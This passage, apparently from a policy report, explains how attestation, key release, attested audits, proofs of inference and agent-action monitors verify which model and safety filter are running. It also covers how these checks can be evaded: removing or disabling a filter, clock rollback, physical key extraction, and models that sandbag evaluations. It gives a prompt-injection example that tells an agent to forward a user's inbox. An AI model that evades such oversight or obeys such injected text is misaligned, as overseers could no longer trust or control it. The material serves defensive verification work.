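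The evidence includes the program's public key to prevent a relay. Suppose the company has one approved machine and one ordinary server. The ordinary server could request M's key, pass the random number to the approved machine, and submit the valid evidence it gets back as its own. But the key service encrypts M's key with the public key in that evidence, so only the program on the approved machine can decrypt it.

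The key service also needs a record, made in advance, of which manifest applies. Otherwise the company could write a lenient one and sign it with its own keys, and the signatures would be valid. In OPAQUE's example, the service itself stores the identity of the agreed manifest and ignores any other.

This arrangement also helps with completeness, because every working copy under WCM needs a key, so the key service's log should list all the machines that have ever run M. The list stays complete as long as nobody gets the weights or the key out of a TEE.

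### A removed filter

Suppose the approved software consists of the server program S, the filter F and a settings file C. The hardware keeps a running measurement r, which starts at zero. Whenever the machine loads a component, the hardware replaces r with a hash of the old r joined to the hash of the new component. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining:

r₁ = H(0 ‖ H(S))
r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ H(F))
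r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ H(C))

The manifest lists r₃. An engineer at the company then decides that F makes the service too slow and removes it. The machine now loads S and then C, so the final value is H(r₁ ‖ H(C)) instead of r₃. The key service doesn't find this value in the manifest, so it does not release the key.

The engineer can't repair the measurement afterwards, because the hardware lets software add to r but not set it. Rewriting S to report F's hash without running F wouldn't help her either, because the operating system measures S before starting it. The rewritten S would give a different r₁, which would make every later value of r wrong too.

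OPAQUE's public example demonstrates the same decision. In Siddique's run, it released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". The message doesn't identify which component changed, so a company that had installed a harmless security patch would get the same refusal as one that had removed F.

The engineer might instead leave F in place and start the server with a setting that makes F block nothing. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a similar system that covers this case. A machine that runs the right program with different start-up arguments gets the encrypted weights but no key. Confidential AI, which sells the system, found this harder to build than it expected. An attestation usually covers what a machine loads when it boots, but data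 centres start most programs later, in separate packages called containers. Two containers on one machine then have identical attestations, whatever is in them. If F ran in its own container, the company could remove it without changing the boot measurement. Confidential AI therefore had to give each program its own identity and tie that identity to the attestation evidence. Anyone who writes "filter F switched on" into a release policy should check whether the measurement covers each program or only what the machine loads at boot.

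### Which terms of the licence a key can enforce

The scheme suits M and F well. It could also restrict a model to named machines, because the evidence comes from an identifiable chip. It could enforce an end date too, because permission expires. For country R, the key service would also have to request a timed signal from the same chip before each renewal.

The key service still can't check whether the surveillance term is kept, because it never receives the prompts. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) points out that protected memory keeps the machine's owner away from the weights but doesn't limit what a model with tools does through the connections it is allowed to use. Microsoft recommends putting a separate program between the model and its tools that permits only listed actions. A developer could have that program measured along with F. The program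 might then stop M from querying a database of phone locations, but it wouldn't stop an employee from pasting the same records into a prompt.

Expiry gives the developer some indirect control over what M is used for. If a journalist or an auditor finds out about the surveillance, the developer can ask for the next renewal to be refused. If it is, M stops working on all the company's machines.

A military customer would probably see this as a threat. Anthropic could tell the court that it had no means of disabling Claude during an operation, but with WCM it would have had one. Because both the developer and the custodian sign the manifest, one possible compromise is to make the custodian a third party, or another part of the government, and let it withhold renewal only for reasons listed in the contract. That would protect the customer if the supplier changed its mind, but the restriction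 would then depend on the custodian's willingness to enforce it.

Releasing a key also proves nothing about how M behaves. Siddique stresses that an approved measurement identifies the software the parties expected but does not make it safe. Linking a running model to its safety test results takes a further step, which a proposal called Attestable Audits tries to provide.

### How finished the format is

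WCM is a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and a public set of 91 tests. According to Pogorelec, the public demonstration runs the key service and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic hardware evidence and a placeholder key. It uses no TEE and loads no model. The 91 tests all pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip checking GPU signatures. They are good evidence that the decision logic works as written, but they give no evidence that weights would stay secret on a real machine.

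OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, though this is its own account of its own product. It adds that two independent builds of the kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds let an outsider confirm that a program came from the published source code, but they are little evidence that the code is secure.

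In his article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Siddique calls the test run a self-test, not independent certification, and argues that an open format needs implementations by other people. He also points out that a Python program can change its status to "expired" without wiping the key from memory. The developer's control over the company's use of the model depends on that wipe, so a developer shouldn't trust the format with an expensive model until someone has demonstrated the wipe on real hardware.

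### Cohere's Model Vault, where the customer checks

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, already sells a service built on the same technique with the roles reversed. The customer worries about the supplier and withholds its prompt until the check succeeds. The service, Model Vault, gives each customer a dedicated copy of a model on machines that Cohere manages. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere added an encrypted version on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge. Customers can run Cohere's own models or open ones such as Gemma and Qwen, according to Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview*.

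Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes a proxy, a small program that runs on the customer's side. At the start of every session, the proxy fetches a public key and attestation evidence from the deployment. It checks that the hardware is genuine, that the measurements match approved values, that the evidence is fresh, and that the public key belongs to the TEE that produced the evidence. It encrypts and sends the prompt only if every check passes. Otherwise, it refuses to connect and no data leaves the customer.

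How the proxy checks a machine depends on the processor. With AMD chips, the proxy sends its own random number and examines the raw evidence itself. With Intel chips, an Intel service called Trust Authority checks the machine and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes, and the proxy verifies Intel's signature on the token. Customers using Intel chips therefore do less of the checking themselves and rely on Intel for the result. If an Intel machine's firmware, the low-level software built into it, lacks the latest security patches, Cohere's app shows a warning but does not treat the check as failed.

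That app displays a green shield beside each protected model, and clicking it opens the measurements. Cohere warns customers not to rely on the shield, because the display is "not proof of the environment that served a particular request". Nothing links the display to the connection that carried the prompt, so the shield could stay green even if an attacker, or Cohere itself, sent a customer's traffic to an unprotected machine. The proxy would detect this, because the unprotected machine has no private key that matches the evidence. Regulators and licensors should be equally cautious if they are offered a dashboard or screenshot as evidence of compliance.

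Cohere also decides which measurements count as approved. For the AMD version, it signs each release of the approved values and records the release in a public log, where anyone can compare the values with their own measurements. But a customer who has never seen the code behind a hash learns only that the code hasn't changed. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so auditors can confirm that it doesn't record or leak data.

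Cohere's *Security Model* sets the goal that no party to the service, including Cohere, can read prompts or answers. Some customers want this. Kerner mentions reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September after Anthropic changed how long it keeps data. But a supplier that can't read prompts can't look for misuse in them. A filter inside the TEE can still refuse a request, and the customer or an auditor can verify that the filter is there. Human review of suspicious conversations, which OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon partly depends on, would conflict with Cohere's goal. Services like Cohere's therefore make it harder to find out what people use a model for, even though they make it easier to check which model and filter are running.

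### Which providers offer it

In May 2026, Ansari found that none of four large providers offered TEE attestation through its main interface. OpenAI has since moved in that direction, introducing a feature called Private Inference in September and announcing a trial with a small group of business customers on 25 November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Anthropic worked on a design with the security company Pattern Labs, and their *Confidential Inference Paper* covers the protection of model weights as well as users' data. But in November Anthropic conceded, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), that someone who queries a model still cannot check that the named model produced the answer.

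Smaller companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice use TEEs as a selling point. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says that TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter recently cut off three providers after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs only TEEs. A secret can leak without anyone breaking a TEE, either on the way to the protected machine or from an approved program that keeps logs, so customers should find out where the protection starts and ends before relying on the label.

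### What it costs in speed

How much the protection slows a model down depends heavily on the software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, changing only whether the protection was on. A well-tuned system lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, the amount of text it can produce in a given time. Standard software without the tuning lost 30 to 40% in the worst configurations. The slowdown for training a model on the eight chips was 10 to 13%.

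Asad and Grunseid traced most of the loss to communication. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but the processor has to encrypt every command it sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds each time. In a test program that imitates a language model, producing the next piece of text took 181 commands, so encrypting them added about 2.2 milliseconds. The whole step went from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled the commands into one, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it. Traffic between GPUs also has to be encrypted, and bundling does not remove that delay. This is why training slows down more, and why a model spread over eight GPUs loses more speed than one spread over four.

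Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which benefits from low figures, though they give enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Studies of older chips found larger slowdowns. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss in throughput on the H100. The loss shrank as the machine handled longer inputs and more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the H200, the H100's successor. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited about 21% longer for answers from a small model and 27 to 30% longer for answers from a larger one. That study measured waiting time at a fixed rate of requests, so its figures are not directly comparable with losses in throughput.

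An overhead of a few per cent is minor for a developer that would otherwise refuse to hand over its weights at all. Other overheads are harder to quantify. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the start-up of protected machines, though these delays matter to a service that adds and removes machines all day. NVIDIA also disables some of its performance-measuring tools in protected mode because they could leak data, which makes tuning more laborious.

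### Who approves the approved values

Every check so far compares a measurement with a list, so whoever controls the list decides which measurements pass. In NVIDIA's design for running proprietary models on customers' machines, described in its *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner defines the approved measurements, and a separate key-release authority stores and applies them. If a dishonest administrator at that authority added the measurement of a server without F, that server would pass every later check. NVIDIA states that its design does not protect against this.

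One remedy is to run the key service itself inside a TEE, as Confidential AI does. Others can then measure its code, and an administrator who altered the code would change the measurement. Another remedy is to keep public logs of attestations and code changes, which Miller describes. An auditor can use them to work out later what ran on a given day. If a developer's customers refuse values that are not in the logs, the developer cannot approve a weaker filter for one favoured customer without leaving a record.

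The approved program may also be flawed. If it contains a function that exports the weights, the attestation will still confirm that the company is running the approved program. The customer, in turn, worries that the developer's program might copy the customer's data. NVIDIA's design does not protect against a malicious program from the model's owner, so the customer has to use its control of the network to stop data from leaving. NVIDIA believes that the parties can usually agree on signed files, network rules and logging rules without reading each other's source code. For sensitive data, it suggests a source review, an outside audit, or a build that others can reproduce. A reproducible build seems well worth requiring for a term like "filter F switched on", because a third party can then confirm that the hash on the list belongs to a program that sends every request through F.

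### Updates

Software changes often, and its measurements change with it. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* notes that a change to any component covered by the policy can change the evidence and therefore the decision to release the key. In practice the developer has to approve the new measurement before the company installs an update, or M will not restart.

The developer also has to remove old values from the list. Suppose version 1 of the server has a security flaw that could let an insider read the weights, and version 2 fixes it. As long as version 1 remains on the list, the company can reinstall it and still get the key. If the developer removes version 1 immediately, every machine that has not yet updated stops at its next renewal. A grace period of a week or two allows time to update, but the company can still use the flawed version until the period ends.

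Letting the company approve its own updates would avoid this trouble, but the company could then approve the removal of F. Microsoft recommends that all updates come through a trusted build system, so that a change made on site shows up as a mismatch rather than becoming the new standard unnoticed. Training M further on the company's own data raises a similar problem, because no existing manifest covers the new weights. WCM's tests include such derived models, which depend on signed records of their descent, like those that come up in US federal purchasing.

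### The chip makers' keys

All these signatures lead back to a chip maker. Cohere's proxy relies on AMD's certificates or Intel's token service for the main processor, and on NVIDIA's attestation service for the GPU. A customer who distrusts the people running Intel's service can request another report proving that the service ran unmodified code inside Intel's TEEs. This protects against a rogue employee but doesn't help a customer who distrusts Intel itself, because Intel designed those TEEs.

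This is probably acceptable to two American companies, which already trust the same firms to make processors without back doors. It is more awkward for a foreign government that sets up a sovereign cloud so that it can rely less on American suppliers. Under WCM, its access to the model would depend on certificates from American chip makers, and any of those companies could revoke its certificates, perhaps on orders from the American government.

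### Sites that cannot renew

Renewal requires a connection to the key service, which some of the customers most eager to run models themselves don't have. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that its sovereign cloud products would support large models at completely disconnected sites. In its security guidance, Microsoft treats key release as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state, but accepts that disconnected sites can't rely on live revocation. These sites have to check the evidence locally and postpone risky operations if the hardware can't supply acceptable evidence.

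The developer could grant a disconnected site a longer lease, but a company that broke the terms could then keep using the model until the lease expired. A lease might last an hour for a connected data centre, but it might have to last three months for a ship at sea, which would make the restriction much weaker. A key service on the ship would allow short leases again, but the customer would have physical control of it. A courier could instead bring signed renewals, which is slow but lets the custodian decide whether to renew.

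The serving program also needs a reliable way to tell when its lease has run out. If it relies on a clock the machine's owner controls, the owner can set the clock back and keep M running indefinitely. Siddique mentions the need for a suitable time source but doesn't specify one. The key service can supply the time to a connected machine with each renewal, but a disconnected machine needs a clock that its owner can't adjust.

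### Physical access

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection of widely used TEEs. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks and side channels (indirect leaks, for example through timing) from the threats its design covers. Pogorelec points out that in WCM, a valid signature therefore looks the same whether it comes from an authorised chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. OPAQUE refers users to the research and does not claim to have solved the problem.

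This matters more for weight custody than for Cohere's service. Cohere's customers are protecting their prompts from a supplier and a cloud company, whose staff would have to tamper with machines in a guarded data centre. A successful attack would expose the prompts that passed through while it lasted. Under WCM, the party with a motive to attack owns the building, can take as long as it likes, and needs to succeed only once. After extracting the weights, it can run M without F on any hardware, and expiry and revocation won't affect that copy.

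The usual response is to add physical safeguards, which Microsoft recommends for whatever measurement cannot detect. These could include seals, cameras and surprise inspections. The developer could also require that the machines be kept in a data centre run by someone other than the customer, but many customers want custody arrangements because they refuse to do that. The tamper-proof enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose would help more if it were built.

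How much the weakness matters depends on the customer. Without WCM, an employee can remove the filter in an afternoon by editing a file, and call it a mistake. With WCM, the company has to deliberately attack its own hardware, which takes specialists and would be very hard to explain in court. Most businesses will not do that to save some computing time, but a government that wants the model badly enough has the specialists and need not fear legal action.

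## Attestable Audits: linking a tested model to the one in service

A key service can check that a company runs the approved weights, but someone first has to decide which weights to approve. Suppose a law lets companies serve only models that have passed a certain safety test. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator currently can't confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets. The developer could submit a cautious version for the test and then serve a cheaper or less restrained one.

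Handing the weights to the auditor would solve this, but few developers would agree to it. If the auditor sent the questions to the developer instead, the developer could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposed running the test inside a TEE that neither side can look into and having the hardware sign the result.

### From the test to the answer

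The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test, which consists of the questions and a program that asks them and scores the answers. Three steps follow, each in a freshly started TEE:

1. **Preparation.** The developer sends the encrypted model M to a TEE, which compresses it into a smaller version, M_q. The TEE hashes both and signs a statement that M_q came from M. A developer that doesn't need a smaller version can skip this step.
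2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and produces a single overall score, R, with a signed statement that ties R to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. **Service.** A new TEE fetches these statements from a public registry. The developer loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash is not the one in the statements. The user checks the TEE's attestation, sends an encrypted prompt, and gets back an answer with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R.

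The developer never sees the questions, the auditor never sees the weights, and the owner of the machine sees neither. A dishonest auditor could write a test program that tries to leak the weights through its result, but a single score can carry little information.

The registry contains the score, the signed statements, and the hashes of the model and the test. It also contains the TEE's base software and build instructions, so anyone can rebuild the software and compare the measurement. To confirm that the model in service is the audited one, a user checks the hardware maker's signature on the record and looks up the model's hash in the registry. If the model gives a harmful answer, the user can take the record to the regulator as proof that a model with a passing score produced that answer.

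A developer that controls the network might stop a bad score from reaching the registry, adjust the model and test it again. Schnabl and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that block communication. A regulator could counter this one by requiring an entry in the registry before each test starts, so that it would notice a missing result.

### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It responded to 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which involve answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU), summarizing news articles (XSum) and replying to chat messages that may be toxic (ToxicChat).

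The model produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second in the TEE. The same number of processor cores without the TEE produced 2.04, so the isolation reduced speed by only about a tenth. A GPU running the uncompressed model produced 202. Generating 100,000 tokens would therefore take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU. It would cost $5.80 in the TEE and 12 cents on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but according to its price table, that figure is for an ordinary processor without a TEE.

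Schnabl and colleagues had not tried a TEE with a GPU, which they expected to cut the overhead to about five times. That now looks pessimistic, because Asad and Grunseid lost only a few per cent on eight protected GPUs in 2026. The published protocols omit the replacement of old keys and protection against replayed messages, both of which a real service would need. A user might also still reconstruct part of a model by sending it enough prompts.

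The signed statement from the preparation step proves that M_q came from M, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model got 51.4% of the MMLU questions right in the TEE, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one on the GPU, although other settings also differed. A developer that tests M_q but serves M is reporting a different model's score, and could search for a compression that happens to score well. Protected GPUs can now run large models, so a law could reasonably require testing the exact version in service.

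### A pass on a poor test

An attested score can be genuine and still be little evidence of safety. In the prototype, the compressed model gave toxic answers to 12 of the 500 chat messages, or 2.4%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.1%, so the same model might pass or fail a legal limit of 3% by luck. Only 1.78% of the ToxicChat messages, or about nine in 500, are attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, so the score measures almost nothing about determined misuse. A small classifier labelled which answers were toxic, and its mistakes also affect the score.

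More questions would reduce the role of luck. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is a harder problem. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately do badly in evaluations, which would help them pass a test for dangerous abilities. Every hash would still match, because the weights in service would be the same as those tested.

Keeping the questions secret also prevents outside experts from criticising them, so a great deal depends on the regulator that agreed to the test. But attestation makes a bad test easier to replace. Each score in the registry belongs to one version of the test, so a regulator that discovers a flaw can find every model that passed that version and order a retest by a deadline. A key service like the one in WCM could enforce the deadline by refusing to renew the key of any model without a new result.

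### A proof without a trusted chip

Zero-knowledge proofs can link an answer to a model without a TEE. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the developer to one set of weights, and attaches a proof to each answer showing that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the results. Many provers handle these sums with a method called sumcheck, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. For example, suppose a tiny model has two weights, 2 and 5, and a user enters the inputs 3 and 4. The developer claims that the output is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26.

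1. The developer draws a straight line through the weights, w(t) = 2 + 3t, which equals 2 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1. The user does the same with the inputs and gets x(t) = 3 + t.
2. The developer multiplies the two lines and sends the result, p(t) = 6 + 11t + 3t². The user checks that p(0) + p(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
3. The user picks a random number, say 10, and calculates p(10) = 416.
4. The developer uses the commitment to prove that w(10) = 32. The user calculates x(10) = 13 and checks that 32 × 13 = 416.

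Suppose the developer secretly used a cheaper model with weights 2 and 4, and claimed an output of 22. It would have to send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22, such as 6 + 8t + 2t². At t = 10 this gives 286, but the commitment still gives 32, and 32 × 13 is 416, so the check fails. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of t. Real systems choose t from an enormous range, so a cheat has almost no chance of passing.

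With more weights, the two sides repeat the exchange. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. For steps that aren't sums, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. The developer can also derive the random numbers from a hash of its own messages, which lets anyone check the proof later without talking to the developer.

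The example is not yet zero-knowledge, because the user has learned that w(10) = 32 and could work out both weights from a second proof with a different random number. Sable, a prover from November 2026, has the same weakness on a larger scale. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and therefore intends the current version for open-weight models. Zero-knowledge systems prevent the leak by mixing random values into the answers.

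### How long proofs take

Proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites another that took 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prover it developed with several universities and companies. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. A single H100 proved about 110 tokens per second when handling 24 requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 17 tokens per second for one request at a time. At the higher speed, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster than the only earlier proof of this model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin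 (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Another recent system, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), is closer to an audit because it proves how well a committed model does on inputs that an auditor chose.

| System | Weights in the model | Text covered | Proving time | Hides the weights? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
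| DeepProve (2026) | 0.27 billion | Whole replies | 1 min for up to 86 tokens | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 s | Yes | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 221–226 s | Yes | Razzaq |

The measurements in this table used different machines and amounts of text, so only large differences between them are meaningful. DeepProve's developers report up to 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for a text of 16 tokens. Going from 4 tokens to 32 made the proof only about 1.8 times slower, so most of the proving time for a short text probably doesn't depend on its length.

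Proofs also differ in what they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the most likely continuation of the preceding text, according to Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve does not check the random sampling usually used to select a model's words, and it accepts a reply as complete even if the provider cut it short. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random sampling and the stopping point.

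Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary GPU arithmetic varies with the order of the additions. Sable's version agrees with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version disagreed with the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For the law in question, the developer would have to test and serve the whole-number version, because otherwise the proof would be about a model that nobody uses.

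*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the substitute by checking random pieces of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. If at least half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss the error is at most 2^-105. But with the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every reply and still pass. The check is therefore good enough to catch a switch to a smaller model, but not a provider that keeps its errors below that limit. It is also slow so far, taking 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme that takes milliseconds, but its proofs reveal some of the weights.

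### Choosing between a TEE and a proof

A TEE can hide the auditor's questions from the developer. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the model itself and so has to see them. The auditor can withhold the questions until the developer has published its commitment, which stops the developer from training on them first, but the auditor can't safely reuse them for a later version. When the model is in service, a TEE can also hide users' prompts from the provider.

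The TEE is also much faster. A well-tuned one adds an overhead of a few per cent, while FlashProve, according to Pogorelec, needs 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally. That is too much for proving every answer from a busy service, but a test happens only once. If the test's prompts and replies totalled 100,000 tokens, with no request over FlashProve's limit of 1,024, one H100 could prove them all in about 15 minutes. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. For answers in service, a regulator could demand proofs of a random sample. It would have to choose the sample after the answers had been sent, because otherwise the developer could use the audited model for those answers alone.

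Proofs require less trust than attested audits, in which everyone has to trust the TEE's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makes of TEE so that each verifier can choose which signature to believe, but then a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights and the questions. A proof depends on cryptography and software. Claude helped to build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. A bug in the program that checks proofs could make it accept a false one, and a bug in the program that makes them could leak weights.

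A proof also doesn't show which machine did the work, so it can't show that a restriction to country R was kept. It may be best to run the audit in a TEE, since both sides have secrets to protect during the audit, and to spot-check the service with proofs. The audit's TEE would then have to calculate the proof system's commitment as well as the ordinary hash. Otherwise nobody could tell that the commitment and the hash belong to the same weights.

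### From the model to its actions

Many models now work as agents, which use tools to send emails, search files or run commands. An audit of the model's answers does not cover what the agent does with those tools. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) describe a system that attests to those actions. They designed it for the regulatory sandboxes in the EU's AI Act, which are controlled environments where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

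Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some product reviews and email the summary to a colleague. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate model turns the request into a manifest, which lists the expected tool calls in order, the operations the tools may request from the operating system, the laws that apply and the conditions for stopping. If one of the reviews contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the agent may try to obey it. A monitor inside the TEE compares each tool call with the manifest and blocks the forwarding call because it isn't listed.

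The monitor records every call and its verdict in a hash-chained log, much like Sharif's chain of records. The hardware signs the last hash in the chain, together with a hash of the log's structure, so any regulator with a copy of the log can detect later changes.

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on an Intel processor and an H100, with three small open-weight models as agents and simulated versions of 40 services such as Gmail and Slack. The monitor blocked every unauthorised tool call and allowed every authorised one. It can't detect operations that a tool performs internally, so on its own it stopped only 74% of forbidden system operations in a set of 100 cases. Adding operating-system restrictions raised this to 100%. All the checks and signatures added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the overhead of the TEE itself.

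The perfect scores are less impressive than they sound because the monitor compares hashes, so any difference from the plan counts as a violation, and the simulated tools returned only placeholder responses. A real agent often learns something mid-task that calls for a different step. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless departures from the plan. They consider this tolerable in a sandbox, but it would be a serious drawback in everyday service. The hardware's signature also does not directly confirm that the operating system's restrictions were in place, a gap they leave for future work.

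### What "permitted" says about purpose

KNOX permits an action mainly because the action follows from the user's request. The design protects against attackers who tamper with outside material, but it assumes the request itself is honest. If a security officer asks an agent to map a protest movement's contacts from private messages, the manifest will list the necessary tool calls, and the signed log will show that the agent made them.

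KNOX considers purpose only in its legal check. Before an agent discloses personal data, KNOX describes the disclosure by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and grounds for sharing. A language model then assesses whether it complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or HIPAA, the American law on health records. In an example from Duddu and colleagues, a hospital's agent sends a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment. The model might assess the disclosure differently if the recipient were a marketing company. In the tests, the model blocked all the illegal disclosures by two of the agents but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it allowed 90 to 96% of the legal ones. Even a perfectly accurate model could not verify that the insurer uses the results for payment, because nothing inside the TEE shows what the insurer does with them.

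A licence could replace the text of the GDPR with its own surveillance term, but it would probably do better to turn the purpose into something a computer can check. For example, the manifest could require a warrant that names the people concerned and is digitally signed by a court before the agent opens their messages. The court would judge the purpose, and the monitor would only confirm that the court had done so. This wouldn't restrain a government whose courts sign whatever it asks for, or an officer who later uses the results for something else.

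An attested model can therefore still be used for forbidden purposes, but a good audit makes some of those uses harder. An auditor can test whether M refuses plain requests to track people, and attestation then ensures that the company serves the version that refuses. If an officer disguises the request, an inspector may still be able to use the log to compare the tools and data the agent used with the warrants. The officer could avoid this check by running the agent on a machine without KNOX.

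## Hosted models: testing providers' promises from outside

Most people who use a model never see its weights or the machine it runs on, so they have to trust that the provider runs the model it advertises and treats their prompts as promised. A common promise is zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not routinely store prompts or answers after processing a request. This is also a use restriction, but one the customer places on the provider. In November 2026 the security company Dragos published evidence that several providers had failed to keep prompts private, including prompts sent under ZDR.

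### What Dragos planted

Between July and November, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Every prompt contained canaries, planted data that gives a signal if someone later opens or reuses it. Moore (2026) announced the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, and KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes the method. Each prompt had its own web links and keys to Amazon cloud accounts. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and logged everything anyone did in them. Dragos could therefore tell from a login which prompt someone had read, where Dragos had sent it and which privacy setting it carried.

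A request may pass through several companies before it reaches a model, and any of them could leak it. To map these routes, Dragos put an image link in each request, which revealed the address of any system that fetched the image. It also sent slightly faulty requests. Each company wrapped the next company's error message in its own, which exposed the chain. Dragos traced about two thousand routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

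### What set the canaries off

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing prompts from three companies that host models, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, Dragos had sent one provider a couple of hundred keys in prompts during a few short periods in late October, and the attackers took every one. They tested some within hours and tried to add their own users to the accounts.

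The provider had rejected some of those requests before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, and KBY Technologies points out that a retention setting could not have protected a request copied at that stage. Dragos's explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed the cause. The stolen ZDR requests came from the other two breaches, where the attackers may have got in some other way.

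Other canaries were triggered without a break-in. Dragos found an online market that sends each request to the lowest-priced seller, and some sellers were logging and reading the prompts. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to a server with them. Another company was forwarding some of its customers' requests to this market without disclosing it, and told Dragos that it had stopped.

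Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Dragos identified the Chinese developer MiniMax as the company that exposed users' data.

### What the providers answered

*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, summarises MiniMax's reply of 24 November. MiniMax said its security system had copied links from some forwarded requests, including requests marked ZDR, into a log and automatically opened some of the links. It says it has switched the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links. It also says it found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders in the requests it checked.

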